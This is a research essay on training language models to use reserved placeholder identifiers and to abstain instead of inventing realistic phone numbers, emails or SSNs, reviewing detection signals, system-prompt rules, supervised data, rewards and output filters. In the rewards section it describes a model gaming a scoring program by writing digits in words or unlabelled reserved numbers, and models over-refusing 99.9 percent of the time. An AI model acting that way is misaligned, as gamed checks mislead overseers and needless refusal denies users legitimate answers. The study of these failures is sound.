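The ten advertising Social Security numbers have a different weakness, since each is also a well-formed Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN). People who must file American taxes but can't get a Social Security number receive an ITIN, which has the same format and begins with 9. The US tax agency's staff manual (IRS, 2025) lists the permitted fourth and fifth digits as 50 to 65, 70 to 88, 90 to 92 and 94 to 99. The advertising numbers begin with 9 and have 65 in that position.

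The overlap probably arose when the IRS ran short of numbers. The Utah Office of Recovery Services' *Case Management* quotes older IRS guidance in which the range began at 70, so 65 was not yet in use. The IRS could give one of the ten numbers to a taxpayer without the Social Security Administration breaking its promise never to issue them. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the IRS may skip them, although its manual lists only 89 and 93 as reserved for other programs. If the IRS did issue one, the overlap would be permanent, because it doesn't reassign ITINs. Numbers beginning with 666 avoid the problem.

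Supporters of the default can reply that realistic values fail far more often. About 889 million numbers fit the Social Security Administration's rules, and it has issued more than 450 million of them. An invented number that fits the rules therefore has roughly an even chance of belonging, or having belonged, to a real person. An invented American phone number has a 37 to 58 percent chance of currently belonging to someone. The failures of reserved values described here are one wrong database entry and an overlap that may never have affected anyone.

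Errors involving reserved values are also easier to correct. Microsoft had to change how its service handled one domain. If Outlook users had made up 10,000 different domains for their dummy accounts, thousands of domain owners could have needed a warning.

However, when everyone uses the same value, one error affects all of them. Microsoft's error lasted nearly six years, and training models to use reserved identifiers by default would send more traffic to the same few domains. Developers who do this should therefore test those domains regularly, for example by checking that they still refuse mail and that common set-up services return no server for them. Developers should also compare the model's phone ranges with the regulators' current lists.

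### A fallback for each identifier

The fallbacks in the table are for cases where no reserved value exists, or where the reserved value won't work.

| Identifier | Reserved set available | Known failure or limit | Best fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number in a country with a fictional range | From 30 Australian mobile numbers to 1,000 in each British range | Small ranges lead to repeats; some validators reject British mobile numbers | Reserved numbers from another area code, or the user's own number |
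| Phone number in India, China and other countries without a known range | Apparently none | A foreign reserved number may match a local subscriber's | Hidden digits in fiction; the user's own number in tests |
| Web domain | example.com, .invalid and others | example.com has a working website | .invalid, or a domain the user owns |
| Email address | Any address at a reserved domain | Outlook's set-up service sent example.com users to a company's servers; many sign-up forms reject the addresses | The user's own address with a plus sign and a tag |
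| Social Security number | Ten advertising numbers | All ten are also well-formed ITINs | A number beginning with 666, or a visible blank |
| Payment card number | Payment companies' test numbers | They work only in test mode | A visible blank |
| Personal name | None | A rare name with a job and a town may fit one real person | A common name without a real employer or town |
| Street address | None | A dummy address may be a real place | An invented street in an invented town |
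| Social-media handle | None | Somebody may own the handle or register it later | @[HANDLE] |
| Package name | Apparently none | An attacker may register the name | [PACKAGE NAME], or a package the user controls |

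## Whether a model can tell it is inventing, and how to train the default

When a user asks for a short story or fifty dummy customers, the wording makes clear that the model should invent the details. A request for the hardware shop's phone number contains no such hint, so the model itself or a program that checks its work has to decide when to use a placeholder or say "I don't know". Several signs can reveal an invented value, but they rarely reveal a real value attributed to the wrong thing.

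### Signs that the model has no value

The probabilities a model assigns to its output are one sign of whether it is inventing. If it gives each of the last seven digits of a bank's helpline a probability of 97 percent, the whole sequence has a probability of about 81 percent. If it gives each of the last seven digits of the hardware shop's number a probability of only 12 percent, the sequence has a probability of about one in 2.8 million. A program that can read these probabilities could withhold the shop's number.

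Pretraining makes such probabilities fairly trustworthy, but later training can make them less so. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right. They matched less closely after reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if a program or a person scores them highly.

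Disagreement between attempts is another sign of invention. An invented number usually changes from one attempt to the next, while a recalled number stays the same. A widely used chatbot gave Kalai and colleagues three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all of them wrong. Phone numbers suit this test particularly well because two invented seven-digit endings would almost never match if the model chose digits evenly. Even if one digit had an 80 percent probability at each place, two attempts would match only about 5 percent of the time.

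Researchers have also found signs inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, that it distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They identified "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular ideas. Some features push the model towards saying that it can't answer, and these are active by default whenever a user asks something. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model said basketball. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise, it apologised and said it couldn't confirm an answer.

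The researchers then changed the features directly. Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, and suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made it express doubt. But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, so the researchers had found only part of the mechanism. Other work suggests that pretraining already teaches a model to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that chat training then uses this ability. A developer would therefore only have to connect the existing signal to a placeholder or an "I don't know".

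These signs appear at different times. A model recognises a name before it writes the first digit, so it can learn to choose between a number and a placeholder at that point. Its uncertainty about the digits shows only as it writes them, and disagreement between answers shows only after two are complete. A program outside the model can wait for both of these later signs.

### Asking twice

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 successor to Kalai and colleagues' paper, used disagreement as a trigger on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA:

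1. The model answers each question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise the model abstains.

The table gives each model's results without and with the check. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Model | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers removed | Correct answers lost |
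|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 33% | 8% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models. It did less for Claude Opus 4.5, probably because that model had already declined about a third of the questions, and it tended to repeat the errors that remained. The models date from late 2025, and SimpleQA asks for facts such as the years when a politician held office. Two invented years can agree by chance much more easily than two invented phone numbers, so the check should catch a larger share of invented phone numbers. The check also roughly triples the number of model runs.

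Every model lost correct answers, so a test that counts only accuracy would make the safer system look worse. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, may still give "I don't know" less credit than a fair answer with an invented detail. On the other nine, a labelled placeholder for the hardware shop's number would score zero, the same as a wrong guess. A developer who trained a model to use placeholders or abstain, then chose the most accurate version, would probably pick the one that had learned to do so least.

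### Why misattributed values slip through

Suppose the model has associated the plumber's number with the hardware shop. Because it is recalling a real number, it gives each digit a high probability and repeats the same number whenever anyone asks. Two attempts therefore match, and the number passes the check.

Other errors can repeat in the same way. Spira and colleagues found that the wrong owners models gave for GitHub projects were often predictable, and that different models shared some of them. If a model keeps giving the same wrong owner, asking it twice and comparing the answers won't expose the error.

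Recognising a name doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact it is asked for. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked about a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known" features, which suppressed the features that lead to a refusal. When the researchers weakened the "known" features enough, the model declined to answer. A local branch of a national chain poses the same risk, because the chain's name appears often in training data but the branch's number may appear once or never.

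In tool calls, a program can check where each value came from without having to determine what the model knows. Tzanis and Klontzas built agents in which ordinary code lists the values in the user's request and the tool's description, and a model picks one for each field or picks "not specified". The agents never write free text, and their 10,888 tool calls contained no invented values. In 86 to 94 percent of cases where a request left out a required value, the agents chose the right tool, filled in the other values and reported the missing one.

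But in two to six cases per agent, they filled the gap with another value from the request. Such an agent could not make up an address for "our accountant", but it might choose the client's address if that was the only one in the conversation. The method also can't be the trigger for factual answers from memory, because a correctly recalled helpline number doesn't appear in the conversation either.

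### Ten thousand requests

A hypothetical case shows how a trigger's mistakes add up. Users ask a model for 10,000 phone numbers. The model would answer 9,000 of these requests correctly and invent a number for the other 1,000. A trigger catches 70 percent of the requests that would get an invented number and misfires on 3 percent of the rest.

| | No known number (1,000) | Known number (9,000) |
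|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 700 false numbers prevented | 270 correct numbers lost |
| Trigger doesn't fire | 300 false numbers given | 8,730 correct numbers given |

The same trigger could make the model write a reserved number or say that it doesn't know. Strangers benefit equally, because neither response sends them a call. If the model says it doesn't know, the 970 users who get that response know at once to look elsewhere, and 270 of them lose only the time it takes to find a number the model could have given. If it writes a reserved number without a label, all 970 may dial it and reach no one.

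The result also depends on how often the model lacks a number. If it lacked only 100 of the 10,000, the same trigger would prevent 70 false numbers and lose 297 correct ones. If a false number does as much harm as a correct one does good, abstaining on this trigger would help overall only if the model lacked the number for more than about 4 percent of requests. If a false number does nine times as much harm, that threshold falls to about half a percent.

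A misfire rate of 3 percent may be optimistic. At Gemini 3 Pro's rates on SimpleQA, asking twice would prevent about 680 of the 1,000 false numbers but lose nearly 1,300 correct ones. The trigger should misfire less on the numbers of banks and other large organisations, which models have seen many times. Misattribution would reduce the benefit. If half of the 1,000 false numbers were misattributed and the trigger caught none of those, it would prevent 350 instead of 700.

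### A rule in the system prompt

The easiest way to set the default is to add a rule to the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. The developer could list the reserved ranges and instruct the model to use them in fiction and samples, and to say when it doesn't know a real number.

Instructions to abstain work well on simple tests. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a 50-question test. With such an instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had an error rate of 6 percent. But 50 questions are too few to show how many correct phone numbers a model would withhold under the same instruction.

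A more exact instruction states the penalty for a mistake. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a version of SimpleQA in which each question included the credit for abstaining. When the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one, including this information raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. When the penalty was three or nine times the reward, the models abstained more often, but all four still guessed so much that they would have scored higher by never answering. A rule such as "give a number only if you are 90 percent sure" would therefore help, but a developer shouldn't expect nine in ten of the resulting numbers to be right.

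Agents also break plainly worded rules. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents that handle customer requests, with instructions that included "You should not use made-up or placeholder arguments." In one conversation, a customer who hasn't given a name asks an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small model, to exchange a camera. The agent searches the shop's records for a John Doe with the zip code 12345, finds nobody, and then asks for the customer's real details. If the shop had had such a customer, the agent might have opened a stranger's account.

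### Supervised examples

In supervised training, a developer trains the model to imitate good answers to many example requests. The examples for this default would include a detective's business card with a number from Ofcom's Leeds range, a question about a shop answered with "I don't have the number", and an invoice task in which the agent stops to ask for an address.

Such examples are cheap to make. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, had a language model write training conversations for about 1.5 cents each, or $75 for 5,000. To teach agents to ask questions, the model removed some required details from a complete request, then wrote the assistant's question and the user's reply. In one conversation, the user wants to know the monthly payment on a $35,000 car, and the assistant asks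 for the down payment and the length of the loan.

After training on the whole set, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B improved from 7.0 to 30.5 percent on test tasks with missing values. IBM's Granite 4.1 3B fell from 19.0 to 16.5 percent on the same tasks, although its overall score improved.

Training examples for factual questions are harder to write, because the right answer depends on what the model knows. Training a model to answer "I don't have the number" when it remembers the number teaches it to abstain when it shouldn't, while training it to give a number it doesn't remember may teach it to produce digits without a source. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on new facts at first reduced the rate of invented answers and later raised it. A developer should therefore first ask the model each question several times, and write "I don't have the number" only where it can't give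 a consistent, correct answer.

Even then, examples may not be enough. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), researchers varied the share of refusals in the examples used to train search agents, but the agents' refusal rates stayed at about 10 to 13 percent. The agents had learned that they could refuse, but had not learned well when to do so.

### Training data that excludes placeholders

Developers often have another model check their training data, and some of these checks reject placeholders. The checker that Saeidi and colleagues used flags any tool call in which a required value is missing or is a placeholder such as "N/A" or "unknown". It accepts only values that appear word for word in the conversation, the rules or the tool descriptions. Crouse and colleagues reject conversations whose tool calls contain hallucinated or placeholder values. They also instruct the model that writes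 the tool calls to use realistic values instead of placeholders.

These checks suit their purpose, since an agent that lacks a customer's address should ask for it. But they would hinder a developer teaching a model to fill a test database with reserved identifiers, because they could remove training conversations in which an agent adds dummy customers with example.com addresses. The instruction to use realistic values could also teach the model to invent realistic addresses.

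One of Crouse and colleagues' examples contains a reserved domain, even though the language model that wrote it was instructed to use realistic values. The user asks for a business card for "John Doe" with a link to a page at example.com. The model wrote the user's part as well as the replies, so it chose the domain itself. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that some models have this habit and that training on strictly filtered data could remove it.

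### Rewards and pattern checks

Reinforcement learning can train the default directly because a program can recognise reserved identifiers. After each answer, the program finds the phone numbers, email addresses and domains, checks them against the official lists, and raises or lowers the score. This is nearly sufficient for short stories, where a reserved number should raise the score and an ordinary one should lower it.

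The same score would do harm if the developer used it on factual questions. The model could give 0113 496 0123 as the hardware shop's number, without any warning, and get full marks. Training would then produce false answers that the program counts as safe. The model might also give reserved numbers for banks whose real numbers it knows, or spell out invented digits in words so that the program misses them.

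Research on abstention suggests that overuse of placeholders is a serious risk. *To Answer or to Abstain* reports an experiment in which models received a small fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing. Models trained with reinforcement learning, without supervised examples first, came to refuse 99.9 percent of the time. This probably happened because a model seldom finds the right answer at the start of training. If a right answer earns 1 point and the model gets 4 in 100 right, guessing earns 0.04 points on average, less than the reward for refusing. Once the model refuses everything, it can't learn which questions it could have answered. Writing a reserved number also requires no knowledge, so a fixed reward for it could have the same effect.

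Adding unanswerable questions to the training data also gave poor results. Models without earlier supervised training refused too often, in one case 52.2 percent of the time, while models with it kept answering unanswerable questions.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several models and sets of questions, changing the reward for "I don't know" directly shifts the trade-off between accuracy and invented answers. Developers can use the reward to control that trade-off, but they still have to decide how many correct answers to give up to avoid false ones, which depends on how much harm a false answer does.

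A safer scoring program would treat each situation separately:

| Situation | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Openly invented detail | A reserved value that suits the request | An ordinary value that may belong to somebody |
| Factual answer | The correct value, with abstaining in between | Any false value, including an unlabelled reserved one |
| Tool call with a missing value | A question to the user | An invented value in a tool that sends or changes something |

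To score a model's factual answers, a developer needs the correct ones. Questions about the phone numbers of shops that don't exist are an exception, because any number the model gives is false. But the model might learn to detect made-up shop names instead of detecting when it lacks the answer, so the training questions should also include real shops whose numbers it can't give correctly.

### A filter on the finished answer

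An output filter doesn't change the model. Before the user sees the answer, a program finds each identifier in it and searches for the same string in the conversation and the tool results. If the string isn't there, the program replaces it with a reserved value or a visible blank.

This can work well for fiction if the program replaces numbers consistently, which it can do by keeping a list of its replacements. If a detective finds a phone number in chapter two and recognises it in chapter nine, both chapters need the same reserved number.

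For factual answers, a filter like this removes correct numbers along with false ones, because the bank's helpline number has no source in the conversation either. Changing only the digits can also make an answer worse. If the model wrote "You can reach the shop on" and an invented number, swapping in a reserved number protects anyone who has the invented one but leaves the statement false. The program should look the number up or rewrite the whole sentence.

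Filters can also make simpler mistakes, such as taking an order number for a phone number or missing an address that code assembles from several parts. Many chatbots display text while the model is still writing, so the filter has to hold back each number until it is complete.

A tool call is easier to check because each value has its own field and nobody has seen the call yet. Saeidi and colleagues trained a second model to review each action before the agent carries it out. If the reviewer rejects the action, the agent gets the reason and tries again. If the agent had made up an invoice address, it could use that second try to ask the user for the real one.

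### Identifiers the training did not cover

A developer can't write training examples for every kind of identifier. A model that has learned to use 555-01 numbers and example.com might also leave a visible blank for a package name, or it might keep inventing package names. It could also extend the pattern too far, for instance by putting 555 in the middle of an Indian mobile number, which would look fictional to an American but could belong to a real person.

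Saeidi and colleagues' results suggest that agents don't reliably carry over what they learn to new areas. They trained their agents only on retail tasks and then tested them on three other kinds of customer service:

| Tasks | Qwen3-8B before training | After training | After training, with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 14.1% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| Airline | 13.5% | 9.5% | 20.5% |
| Telecoms | 31.9% | 30.6% | 38.9% |
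| Telehealth | 32.5% | 37.5% | 32.5% |

The trained agent did twice as well on retail tasks, slightly better on telehealth tasks and worse on airline tasks. Adding the reviewer helped with airline and telecoms tasks but not with retail or telehealth. These results are only weak evidence about placeholders, because the telecoms and telehealth tests contain only 18 and 20 tasks, and the scores measure how often the agent completed a whole task, not how often it invented a value.

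After training, the agent completed the camera exchange in all four attempts, whereas the untrained model failed every time. Yet in the published conversation, the trained agent still began by searching for John Doe at 12345. Saeidi and colleagues had trained it on conversations that ended in success, and a conversation can end in success despite a failed search. A developer who wants to stop agents from inventing values has to score those values directly.

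The training examples could also give the reason for the rule, which is that a made-up identifier may belong to somebody. That reason applies to package names and Indian phone numbers as much as to the identifiers in the examples. It would be easy to test whether the explanation helps a model correctly handle kinds of identifier it wasn't trained on, by leaving several kinds out of the training.

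### An experiment that would settle more of this

A developer could compare three versions of the same model. The first would have no placeholder training. The second would write a reserved identifier whenever it had no source for a real one. In the same situation, the third would abstain, ask a question or leave a visible blank.

A first trial would take little computing. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, reports that 100 steps of reinforcement learning on a model with 3 billion parameters took about 20 A100 GPU-hours, or about five hours on a machine with four A100s. Larger models may have better signals of gaps in their knowledge, so the developer would need to repeat the trial on a larger model before relying on the results.

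Each version would get the same 3,000 requests:

| Requests | What to count |
|---|---|
| 1,000 stories, sample invoices and test files | Reserved values, ordinary values and blanks |
| 1,000 questions about real businesses, half with numbers the original model reliably knows | Correct values, realistic false values, reserved values and abstentions |
| 1,000 tool tasks with a required address missing | Questions to the user, reserved values and realistic false values |

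With 1,000 requests of each kind, the percentages would be accurate to within about three points. The researchers should record whether the model labelled each reserved value, and which false numbers belonged to another business. They should not dial any of the numbers, but they can use published figures on how many numbers are in use to estimate roughly how many calls would reach strangers.

Users will probably rate a realistic false phone number highly until they dial it, so those who ask for a shop's number should try to call the shop before rating the answer. They should dial only numbers that the researchers have already checked against official websites. If the model gave a false number, a recorded message could replace the call. Programmers could load the test files into their own forms, and novelists could judge whether a reserved number spoils a scene. None of these users should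 know which version wrote the answer.

To see whether the rule carries over to new kinds of identifier, the researchers could train on phone numbers, email addresses and domains, then test on card numbers, package names and phone numbers from countries that reserve no numbers for fiction. Half of the training examples could give the reason for the rule.

The results could favour different versions for different requests. If reserved numbers replaced most of the ordinary ones in stories and test files without lowering the ratings, that would support the default for openly invented details. If the version trained on it also gave reserved numbers for shops whose real numbers it knew, the developer would have to narrow the rule or improve the trigger. If people reached the hardware shop sooner with the version that abstains, the model should leave reserved numbers out of that answer.
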